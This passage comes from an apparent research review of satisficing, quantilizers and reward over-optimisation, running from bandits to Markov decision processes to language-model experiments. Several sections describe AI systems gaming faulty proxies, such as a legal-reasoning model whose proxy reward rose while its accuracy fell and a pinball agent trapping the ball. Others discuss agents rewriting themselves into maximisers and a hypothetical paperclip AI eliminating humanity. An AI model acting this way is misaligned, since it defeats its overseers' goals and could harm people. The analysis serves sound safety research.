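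Gui and colleagues propose a test for such failures. They compare the average true quality of the highest-scoring answers, for example the top 1%, with that of all the answers. The difference is also what an agent gains by picking at random from that top share instead of from all the answers. If the difference is negative, this agent does worse than chance as well, and it would have to choose from a wider share to escape the errors. The test needs answers whose true quality is known, so it works for mathematics or code but not for an objective like welfare.

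### Over-optimisation in language models

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. It describes the best-known measurement of this effect, from 2023, in which Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and optimised language models against an imperfect copy of it. As the language models moved further from their starting behaviour, their true score, given by the fixed reward model, first rose and then fell.

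Recent summaries disagree about how general this pattern is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of best-of-N selection and says a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) interprets work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on such methods as allowing four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a decline, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. It also gives a counterexample to any universal rule. A proxy that overstates every answer by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so selecting the top one does no harm.

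The measurements by Gui and colleagues support the second reading. In one experiment, a language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, no quality curve had a statistically supported decline. When they saw only the answer, the share of correct answers among one model's selections peaked at N = 4 and fell by about six percentage points by N = 256. This drop largely disappeared when the question was masked instead of omitted. In a wider set of public data, with 32 answers per question, failures among the top-scored answers were rare and all occurred in code generation.

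Training against a proxy can have much worse results. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a language model trained for legal reasoning. Its proxy reward rose during training, but its accuracy on 320 test examples was 43 percentage points lower afterwards. On these examples, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Because this is a single model, the result shows that severe over-optimisation can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

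Best-of-N selection chooses among answers sampled from the original model, much as a bandit agent chooses from a fixed set of arms. Training changes the model itself, so it can come to write answers that the original would almost never have produced, including some on which the proxy is badly wrong.

### Quantilizers

The table of thresholds shows that a fixed cutoff on the proxy, if set high, may admit little except errors. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed fixing the share of acceptable actions instead. Her agent, called a quantilizer, starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q (the top 10% if q = 0.1).

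In the two bandits, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and a uniform base distribution picks at random from the ten arms with the highest proxy values. Its expected true value is about 1.2 in the first bandit and 1.6 in the second, because it picks the faulty arm only one time in ten. Unlike someone setting a threshold, its owner doesn't need to know what proxy values are available.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, gives her main guarantee. The expected loss from using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of acting on the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times, because a q-quantilizer picks any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If the faulty arm causes a loss of 1,000, the average loss is 10 for a random choice among the 100 arms, 100 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 1,000 for the maximising agent. The guarantee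 holds whichever arm is harmful.

A bound relative to the base distribution is useful only if that distribution is safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing with taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. MIRI also acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason may be that the increase in probability compounds across rounds. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses afresh in each of six rounds, a particular harmful sequence of six actions can become up to a million times as likely as under the base distribution.

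Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the case for quantilizing also depends on the direction of the errors. If the proxy may overstate performance by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount, a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance. If the proxy may instead understate performance by any amount but overstate it only by a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from either full optimisation or imitation of the demonstrations.

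Carey's experiments used small simulated systems and are now mainly of historical interest. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise a faulty proxy got high proxy rewards but low true ones. In a pinball game, for instance, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers beat these agents in all three tasks, but they clearly beat an agent that simply imitated the demonstrations in only one, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

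Optimising less strongly may also sacrifice too much performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that it restricts an agent's planning in every task, even where the proxy isn't faulty, and doesn't expect the added safety to justify this. In the first bandit, for example, a threshold of 1 gives up nearly half of the maximising agent's expected true value.

### Corrupted rewards

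*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) first shows that an agent that sees only the proxy can do very little without assumptions about the errors. Suppose a cleaning robot gets the highest possible reward whenever it stands in the shower. Either the shower is short-circuiting its sensor, or showering is truly valuable and some other reward is false. For every possible world, there is another in which all the true rewards are reversed but the robot observes the same ones. An agent that does well in one therefore does badly in the other, so any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

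Everitt and colleagues' positive result assumes that only a few states have false rewards and that high true rewards are common. The agent can also stay in any state, just as an agent in a bandit can keep playing one arm. It visits every state and then stays in a random one whose observed reward is at least δ. They call this quantilising, but with a fixed cutoff it is the same as the satisficing rule in the two bandits.

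With rewards between 0 and 1, the best cutoff is 1 − √(share of false states), and the agent's long-run regret per round is at most 1 − (cutoff)². If at most one arm in 100 is false, the cutoff is 0.9 and the bound is 0.19. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises the observed reward can lose nearly 1 per round. Everitt and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on false rewards occurring in the states the agent would prefer. If false rewards were distributed at random, randomising would gain nothing.

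The rule was tested in a small gridworld. One square gave a false reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while one, two or four goal squares gave a true reward of 0.9. Every other square gave 0.1.

| Agent | True reward, 1 goal | True reward, 2 goals | True reward, 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random state, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Random state, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
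| Random state, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the false square. The agents that chose at random did far better with two or four goals, but the results for one goal don't fit the definition of the rule. The same two squares meet all three cutoffs, so each agent should pick the goal half the time and average about 0.45. Over 100 runs, a result of 0.05 is much too low to be due to chance, so something else in the simulation must have affected it.

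Whether randomness helps can depend on what the agent randomises over. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a state with a falsely high reward. An epsilon-greedy agent reaches the false state whenever it exploits and nearly always when it explores. An agent that picks randomly between the two states, rather than among the actions, chooses the good state half the time.

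### Whether a satisficer would stay a satisficer

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers an agent that, unlike those discussed so far, can rewrite its own decision rule. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so a maximiser yields at least as much expected utility. If a satisficer has a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold and can rewrite itself easily, becoming a maximiser may be a simpler way to reach it. Armstrong concludes that without well-designed rules against this, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

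The argument shows only that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser. Several readers pointed out that an agent already sure of reaching its threshold would be indifferent between becoming one and staying as it is. Its behaviour then depends on how it breaks ties, which the definition of satisficing leaves open.

Another reader gave an example in which a satisficer has to turn itself into a maximiser to meet its threshold. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. She enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. If she turns herself into a maximiser, she will hold out for the 10, which raises her expected prize to 9. A satisficer that chose a whole strategy in advance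 would not need to rewrite itself, but it would have to play exactly as a maximiser does.

A quantilizer has some protection against handing its decisions to a maximiser. MIRI explains that maximising is an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If the base distribution gives this handover a very low probability, the quantilizer will rarely choose it, even if it would raise expected utility.

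One argument for target-matching agents is that they gain nothing from overshooting. One of Armstrong's readers proposed a satisficer whose utility is 1 if the expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. It would strictly prefer not to become a maximiser, which would push the number out of that range. Armstrong answered a closely related proposal by saying that such an agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. That is true of an agent that maximises this function, but the agents in SatisfIA's work accept any policy whose expected total falls in the target range.

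### Whether an exact target prevents extreme actions

The reply rules out becoming a maximiser for certain, but not becoming one with some probability. Suppose Sally is a target-matching agent that wants an expected prize of exactly 8.75. She can plan to refuse the 9 half the time if she wins the toss. She can also toss a second coin before the show and become a maximiser if it lands heads. Her expected prize is then 9 if the coin lands heads and 8.5 if it lands tails, which averages to 8.75. Both plans meet her target, so it gives her no reason to prefer the first.

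The second bandit has the same problem. A target-matching agent with a target average proxy of 1 gets a true value of about 1 if it mixes the two nearest arms. But it can also reach the target by mixing the faulty arm (proxy about 10) with the worst arm (proxy about −2.5). If it plays the faulty arm 28% of the time, the average proxy is 1 and the average true value is about −1.8, far worse than a blind choice. The agent's protection therefore comes from the additional rule of mixing the nearest arms, which the target doesn't require.

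When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, an agent can greatly raise its average proxy reward through rare extreme actions. For example, an agent that normally gets a proxy reward of 0 can average 10 by taking an action with a proxy reward of 10,000 once in a thousand rounds. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for language models trained to stay close to their original behaviour. If the proxy has heavy tails, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while hardly differing from the original on average and achieving no more true value.

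A target for the average at least gives the agent no reason to prefer extremes, but a goal of hitting the target as reliably as possible does. A commenter on Heitzig's post imagines an AI system whose goal is to have a billion paperclips and no more. The system might eliminate humanity to improve its chances, or it might find that ordinary improvements to the paperclip business offered the best odds. The danger comes from maximising the probability of success, even though the target number of paperclips is fixed.

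Heitzig replies that a user of SatisfIA's algorithms also specifies a probability of success well below 100%, so that optimisation does not return "through the backdoor". This removes the agent's incentive to choose a drastic plan, but the agent can still choose one. Suppose an ordinary plan succeeds 95% of the time, a drastic one succeeds 99.99% of the time, and the user asks for a success probability between 90% and 96%. The drastic plan alone succeeds too often, but an agent that carries it out 95% of the time and otherwise does nothing succeeds about 95% of the time, which is within the range.

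An agent that aims for more precision may need more information or control. Estimating an arm's mean ten times as precisely takes about a hundred times as many plays. In a bandit the extra plays only take time, but elsewhere an agent might acquire more instruments or make its surroundings more predictable by restricting what people do. A wide target range reduces this need but makes more policies acceptable, so the choice among them depends more on safety criteria such as those Dima and colleagues suggest.

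### What a bandit can represent

Bandits are a good model of how choosing by a proxy favours options whose proxy is too high. The experimenter gives each arm a true value and a proxy, shows the agent only the proxy, and scores it on the true value. In the two 100-arm bandits the agent knew the proxies from the start, but having to learn them would not remove the problem, because more plays make the agent more certain of an arm's average proxy without giving it information about the true value. In the second bandit, a UCB agent with excellent standard regret, as measured by the proxy, would settle on the faulty arm and then lose about 2.5 in true value per round compared with the truly best arm, and an algorithm that was better at maximising would settle on the faulty arm sooner.

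The result of such a test depends on the errors the experimenter puts in. With the same 100 true values, changing one arm's error changed which rule did better. A simulation can therefore show which kinds of error favour which rule, but finding out which kind a real proxy has requires comparing its highest-scoring options with an independent measure of quality, as Gui and colleagues did.

The other dangers need actions that a plain bandit doesn't contain. Playing an arm doesn't change how the reward is measured, so an agent can find an arm with a faulty sensor but can't tamper with a working one. It can't use one round to acquire resources for the next, because every round offers the same arms with the same means. It also can't rewrite its own rule or build another agent. An experimenter could add an arm called "become a maximiser", but would have to make up both its reward and the harm it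 caused.

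## Evidence from multi-step tasks and language models

Outside bandit problems, an agent's actions often change what it can do next. It may also face more situations than it can list, or suffer a loss that it can't undo. Some of the guarantees for satisficing rules still hold in such tasks, while other claims depend on a few small simulations. Language models raise a separate problem. Nobody programs them with a satisficing or maximising rule, so researchers have to work out from a model's choices how it decides.

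### What makes a bandit simple

The table lists six features of the standard bandit and what happens when a task lacks them.

| In a standard bandit | Without this feature |
|---|---|
| Playing an arm doesn't affect later rounds | A choice that pays well now can lead to poor options later, so the agent has to judge whole plans |
| The agent can abandon a bad arm at any time | One wrong choice can cost reward for ever |
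| The arms' means never change | Old results become misleading |
| The agent keeps a separate average for each arm | Learning about one situation can distort a neural network's estimates for others |
| The agent can try every arm | The agent has to guess the value of untried options from similar ones |
| Someone supplies a threshold that an arm can meet | The designer or the agent has to guess what is achievable |

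Delayed effects make it harder to tell whether an action is good enough. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0.6 now but leads to a state where the agent receives only 0.2 in each of the next five steps. An agent that compares each immediate reward with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the action, but its average reward over the repeated cycle is about 0.27 per step.

No learning rule can protect an agent from some irreversible losses. Suppose an agent must choose between two unmarked doors and can never come back. Behind one door it will earn 0.8 per step, and behind the other 0.3. Whatever its rule, it picks the wrong door half the time. With a threshold of 0.5, its satisficing regret grows by 0.1 per step on average, and its standard regret by 0.25. Only outside information, such as a sign on the door, can improve its chance of choosing correctly.

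Changing rewards undermine constant satisficing regret in a different way. Suppose an agent using Simple-Sat with a threshold of 0.5 has played one arm 1,000 times, with an average reward of 0.8. The arm's mean then drops to 0.3, while another arm's rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The agent stays with the first arm until that arm's overall average falls below 0.5, which takes about 1,500 more plays and adds 300 to the satisficing regret. If it had played the arm 100,000 times before the change, it would need about 150,000 more plays before switching. An agent that averaged only the last 100 results from each arm would react much faster, but its averages would never become reliable enough to stop false alarms.

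Having too many options to list is less of an obstacle. Feng and colleagues proved that, for choices such as prices, satisficing regret can stay constant if similar options have similar rewards. But their agents still face the same options in every round.

### Satisficing in Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, unlike in a standard bandit, actions affect later states. *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes* (Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2025) proves that constant satisficing regret is possible there too, under certain conditions.

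Their agent chooses among policies instead of arms. A policy fixes which action to take in each state, and its value is its long-run average reward per step. Satisficing regret is defined as before, with this average in place of an arm's mean. A task with ten states and three actions in each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies. The agent doesn't have to test each one, because what it learns about an action in one state helps it evaluate every policy that takes that action there.

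Judging a policy by its average reward makes the goal less strict than in a bandit. A policy that alternates between rewards of 1 and 0.2 averages 0.6, so it meets a threshold of 0.5 even though every other step falls short. A user who needs a satisfactory reward at every step would have to state the goal differently.

The algorithm, SAT-RL, works as follows:

1. The agent tries every action in every state a minimum number of times, which is one more than the number of states. It explores further if its data don't yet show a way from each state to every other.
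2. From the results, it builds an estimated model of the task and computes the best policy in that model.
3. If the policy's estimated average reward meets the threshold, the agent plays it until it has visited every state to which the policy keeps returning. Otherwise, it collects more samples of every action in every state.
4. It updates the model and goes back to step 2.

As in the proof for Simple-Sat, the agent's mistakes become so unlikely as data accumulate that the expected total loss from them is finite, however long the task lasts.

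The constant can be enormous, though. One term of the bound, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, is

(number of actions) × (number of states)² × (diameter)^3.5 / (exceeding gap)²

The exceeding gap is now the distance from the threshold up to the best policy's average. The diameter is the expected number of steps on the fastest route between the two states that are hardest to connect. With ten states, three actions, a diameter of ten and an exceeding gap of 0.3, this term is about 10.5 million. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 can't lose more than 0.5 per step, so on this rough calculation the bound guarantees nothing for tasks shorter than about 21 million steps.

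Hajiabolhassan and Ortner suspect that some of this size comes from their proof and not from the problem. They think, for example, that the exceeding gap shouldn't need to be squared. They also show that, for any algorithm, there are tasks in which satisficing regret is at least of the order of the number of actions times the number of states, divided by the satisficing gap. They construct such a task by spreading the arms of a hard bandit over the states of a larger task. This lower bound leaves out the time the agent spends travelling between states, so the true difficulty could lie within a wide range.

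The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which lets it recover from every mistake. The two doors break this condition. SAT-RL relies heavily on the condition, because in a task with ten states the agent takes every action at least 11 times in every state before it first checks a policy against the threshold. If one of those actions destroyed the equipment, the agent would still try it despite its modest goal.

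The bandit result for unreachable thresholds also extends to multi-step tasks. A second algorithm, SAT-UCRL, explores with UCRL2, a maximising method that applies the optimism of UCB to Markov decision processes. If some policy exceeds the threshold, SAT-UCRL has constant satisficing regret. If none does, its standard regret grows like that of UCRL2, at most of order √(T log T) over T steps. If the best policy exactly equals the threshold, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner can guarantee only the bound on standard regret.

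An agent can also have constant standard regret if its threshold lies between the averages of the best and second-best policies. In a bandit, the ideal threshold for RS likewise lies between the averages of the two best arms. But the averages of the best two of nearly 60,000 policies may be much closer together than those of the best two of three arms, so a designer would need to know far more about the task to choose such a threshold.

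These algorithms use satisficing to decide when to stop exploring, but not to plan. In *From Satisficing to Optimization in Online Reinforcement Learning*, a proposal for further research, Ortner notes that SAT-RL computes and plays the optimal policy of its estimated model. In a large task, searching for any adequate policy could be much faster, but the regret guarantee would be weaker because an adequate policy leaves less room for errors in the model. Ortner also wants performance measures that are not based on the worst case, because a worst-case bound has to grow with the number of states and actions even if a good-enough policy is easy to find. Like Simple-Sat, SAT-RL would favour options whose proxy reward is too high.

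Some researchers treat the threshold as a limit on one quantity while the agent maximises another. In a constrained Markov decision process, for example, a delivery robot might make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its energy use below a fixed level. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner describe the best existing result, in which the total violation of the limit stays constant and the standard regret grows as √T. That result assumes that rewards and costs aren't random and that the agent eventually visits every state whatever policy it follows.

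A target can also help an agent that plans with an uncertain model. Planners often maximise the reward in the worst case that the data allow, but Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robust Satisficing MDPs* that this often makes policies too cautious. They instead look for policies whose expected return meets a target, while allowing some shortfall if the model is wrong. The target here sets how much reward the planner can give up to protect against model errors, rather than saving exploration. This could be useful for the planners of Dima and colleagues, whose guarantee requires a correct model.

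### Satisficing with neural networks

The proofs for finite tasks no longer apply when a task has too many states for a table and the agent estimates values with a neural network.

Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the bandit method that weighs an action's quality against the information needed to learn it. They started from an agent that uses a form of Thompson sampling. This agent keeps many plausible versions of the action values, draws one at the start of each episode, and takes the actions that version ranks highest. The satisficing agent instead draws several versions in each state and applies the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to them, where β again sets the weight on quality.

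They tested the agent in three simulated environments:

- an empty 16 × 16 grid with one goal
- a corridor with several goals, where the more distant ones gave larger rewards
- three rivers that met at the starting point, where swimming against a stronger current led to a larger reward.

In the river task, the agent's ambition depended on the value of β. With some values, it settled for the smaller reward at the end of an easier river, while with others it learned to swim up the hardest one. With one value, it learned the optimal behaviour faster than ordinary Thompson sampling did, as had happened in bandits.

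This shows that the method can work with neural networks, but not how reliable it is. Arumugam and colleagues prove no regret bound for the agent. They ran only eight trials in the empty grid and three in the corridor, and describe both tasks as simple tests of the central idea. They also say that β must be tuned separately for each problem, so a user would need to run many trials before benefiting from faster learning. The agent needs more computation at each step than ordinary Thompson sampling.

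Small compromises can add up over a multi-step task in a way they don't in a bandit. The method measures how much an action falls short assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards, but the agent may compromise again in the next state. If an episode offers a single reward of 1 at the end, and each of 100 actions reduces its expected value by 0.005, the agent loses half of the reward. In a bandit where the best arm gives a reward of 1 per round, an agent that settles for an arm that is 0.005 worse loses only half a percent. Dumas's agents had a similar problem when they applied the same relative aspiration at every step.

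RS, which values an arm by its share of past plays times its surplus or shortfall, needs a larger change before it can work in such tasks. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) explains that RS had no mechanism for learning from features. It proposes a version for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information before each choice, such as a customer's age and past purchases. Two customers are rarely identical, so the agent may have no past plays to count for the exact case in front of it. It has to use similar cases to estimate both an option's reward and how much experience supports that estimate.

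Shinriki and colleagues report that Tsuboya, Wakabayashi, Shinriki and others have since extended RS to contextual bandits, tabular reinforcement learning and deep reinforcement learning, and that it was effective in all three. The only limit on regret they cite is the one Tamatsukuri and Takahashi derived for ordinary bandits with an ideal aspiration level. The success of RS in larger tasks is therefore an experimental finding, and it may depend on the tasks and on how the experimenters chose the level. In a task with many states, they may also need to choose a level for each state, because an average reward of 0.5 could be excellent in one state and poor in another.

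Designers who want to apply a bandit theorem to a larger system can check some of its assumptions directly. If a person has already completed the task at the required standard, the threshold is reachable. Designers can also look for states from which the agent can't return, and compare its predictions with new results to see whether its errors are as small as its confidence bounds imply. Earning enough reward in a test doesn't establish all of this, because a maximising agent might earn enough as well. To find out whether the satisficing rule is responsible for the agent's success, designers would need to start from a bandit where the rule works and add one complication at a time. At each stage, they would need to run a maximising agent that is also given the threshold.

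### Language models given bandit problems

An experimenter can turn a bandit into a text task by describing the arms as, for example, coloured buttons. In each round, the experimenter shows the language model the results so far, asks for its next choice, then draws a reward and adds it to the results. The model's weights don't change during the task, so it can learn only from the prompt.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024), an early study of this kind, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many versions of the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it was prompted to reason step by step and given a summary of the past results for each arm. Step-by-step reasoning wasn't enough when the prompt listed the past results without summarising them. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the study is now mainly of historical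 interest, but it showed how much the format of a prompt can affect exploration.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied and colleagues examined why language models explore poorly. The models tended to stay with the best option they had found so far and to repeat options that appeared often in the list of past choices. They also sometimes failed to act on their own correct reasoning. Further training by reinforcement learning, using reasoning the models had written themselves, made them explore more and narrowed the gap between what they worked out and what they did. The tests covered ordinary bandits, contextual bandits and noughts and crosses.

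A model that settles early on one arm may have accepted it as good enough, but it may also be choosing greedily or copying its own earlier choices. An experimenter could separate these explanations with the three arms whose means are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. If the prompt states a threshold of 0.5 and shows a history of 20 plays, 16 of them on the 0.3 arm, a satisficing model would leave that arm because its average is too low, while a model that copies the most frequent choice would stay. Raising the threshold to 0.7 in another run should make a satisficing model reject the 0.6 arm too, but shouldn't affect a greedy one.

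The result of further training also has more than one explanation. A model may learn a general habit of testing options it knows little about, or it may learn only to try several buttons when a prompt describes buttons. Noughts and crosses is a useful additional test because it has several steps, but if a model also trains on that game, its improvement there doesn't show that a skill has transferred from bandits. To show transfer, researchers would have to train the model on bandits alone and test it on tasks with different wording and structure, such as looking for a fault in a machine.

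### Language models told to keep a quantity near a target

Bandit prompts usually ask for as much reward as possible. A few researchers have tested whether language models can aim for a limited amount. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, describes a set of tests based on biology and economics. For example, an animal has to keep its temperature within a narrow range, and overheating harms it as much as cold does. *BioBlue*, a preprint by Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), covers the same work.

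At each step, the model received a short text with the current quantities and the reward for its last action, then decided how much to consume or harvest. The task had no map and nothing to find, so navigation couldn't cause errors. Earlier steps stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them. Where a quantity had a target, the reward fell if the quantity went too far above or below it.

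| Task | What the agent has to do | What the two tested models did |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep one quantity near its target despite random changes | Largely succeeded |
| Two targets | Do the same for two independent quantities | Pushed one quantity far too high, and sometimes neglected one |
| Diminishing returns | Divide a limited harvest between two goals, where each extra unit is worth less | Often pursued one goal and ignored the other |
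| Sustainability | Use a resource without damaging its regrowth | One model used too little, the other too much |

The failures usually began after a period of success, and a model that had started to fail rarely recovered. In the task with two targets, one model increased its consumption at every step. Some runs went well to the end. In the task with diminishing returns, the models did much better when the prompt explicitly told them to balance the two goals. The published summary describes failures as frequent or occasional but gives no rates, so readers can't use it to compare these models with others or estimate how likely a run is to fail.

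Pihlakas and colleagues conclude that the models seem able to pursue several limited goals but have an underlying bias towards maximising a single one. The tests don't establish that the models were maximising their reward. If the target is 10 and the reward is minus the distance from it, a model that raises the quantity to 30 gets −20, whereas a competent reward-maximiser would stay at 10 and get 0. The models that overshot were therefore scoring badly on the reward they saw at every step. They may have confused the quantity with the reward or stopped responding to the reward.

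Pihlakas and colleagues offer several explanations, including that a model increasingly continues the pattern of its recent actions instead of following the original instructions. This would explain the repetitive behaviour they saw in several tasks, and perhaps the accelerating consumption, since a model that has consumed 2, 3 and 4 units may go on to 5. It would also explain why the failures came late, when there was a longer pattern to continue.

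Another possibility is that training has taught the models to treat more as better when they are unsure. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest a related hypothesis, that models may have little reason to balance their goals if training simply adds up the amounts achieved on each. Under a plain sum of two amounts, ten units of one are worth as much as five units of each. Balance scores higher if each amount has diminishing returns. For example, if the score is the sum of the two square roots, five units of each score about 4.5, while ten units of one and none of the other score about 3.2. Pihlakas and colleagues also suggest that a long, repetitive task may gradually shift a model's internal state, somewhat as boredom or stress affects people.

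Pihlakas and colleagues didn't test these explanations against each other, but an experimenter could do so fairly easily. When a model starts to overshoot, the experimenter could give the same quantities to a fresh copy of the model without the earlier conversation. If the copy returns to the target, the history probably caused the overshooting. If it also overshoots, a general preference for more becomes more plausible. The experimenter could also give a fresh copy a history of overshooting that the model didn't write. Pihlakas and colleagues ask what would happen if the prompt showed only the quantities and no reward.

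There is also some evidence that such failures aren't specific to limited goals. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, in which Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. More is better when the goal is making money, yet every model they tested had runs that went badly wrong, for example because the model forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. As in the tests with targets, the failures didn't seem to depend on the conversation reaching its maximum length. Long tasks may therefore cause trouble whatever the goal, so a fair test of limited goals needs a matching task with an unlimited one.

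### Good enough at a price

*SimulCost* (2026) tests whether language models can reach a required accuracy without wasting computation. The models choose the settings for physics simulations, where a finer grid or shorter time steps improve accuracy but require more computation. The best choice is therefore the one that uses the least computation and is still accurate enough. This resembles a bandit with a threshold, except that exceeding the threshold uses extra computation.

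Experts who read the models' reasoning found errors in both directions. Some models chose far finer settings than the task required. They were on average less efficient on tasks with loose accuracy requirements than on tasks with strict ones, which suggests they didn't adjust their settings enough when less accuracy was required. In other runs, a model stopped as soon as the results stabilised, without checking whether its resource use was suspiciously high, and so missed a more efficient solution.

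Neither error shows that a model was trying to maximise accuracy or to satisfice, because some choices seem to have been defaults. The reference solution set the numerical parameter beta to 1.0 in 87% of the questions, but Llama-3-70B chose 1.5 in all 134 of its cases, and Claude-3.7-Sonnet did so in 117 of 134. *SimulCost* attributes such errors partly to defaults from the training data that the models fail to adjust to the task. A default that is higher than necessary will make a model appear to maximise, and a lower one will make it appear to satisfice. Both models are now old, so the figures illustrate the difficulty of interpreting such tests more than they describe current systems.

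Targets that models set for themselves may have other effects. In slot-machine experiments that Pihlakas and colleagues cite, Lee, Shin and colleagues found that language models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes. The models also showed habits seen in human gamblers, such as trying to win back losses. An aspiration level didn't make these models cautious. A gambler who is behind on a target has a reason to raise the stakes, which a player in a standard bandit can't do because they only choose an arm.

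### From a prompt to other behaviour

A theorem about bandits applies to any agent that meets its assumptions. A language model's choices in a bandit prompt, however, are observations of one model in one format, and they generalise to other tasks only if their causes are also present there. A model that explores too little when choosing among coloured buttons might search widely for an error in a program, because its training contained many examples of debugging. It might also hold a simulated temperature steady but buy far too much computing time when it manages a real budget.

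To find out whether a simple test predicts behaviour in longer tasks, researchers need to observe the same models in both. They could measure how far each of twenty models overshoots a target in a simple prompt, and then how often each exceeds a limit in a longer task, such as ordering stock for a warehouse with limited space. If the models that overshoot in the prompt also order too much stock, and general ability doesn't explain the connection, the simple test has some predictive value. Researchers could get stronger evidence by changing the behaviour in one setting and checking whether it also changes in the other. If further training stops a model from overshooting in the prompt but it still orders too much stock, the two failures probably have different causes.
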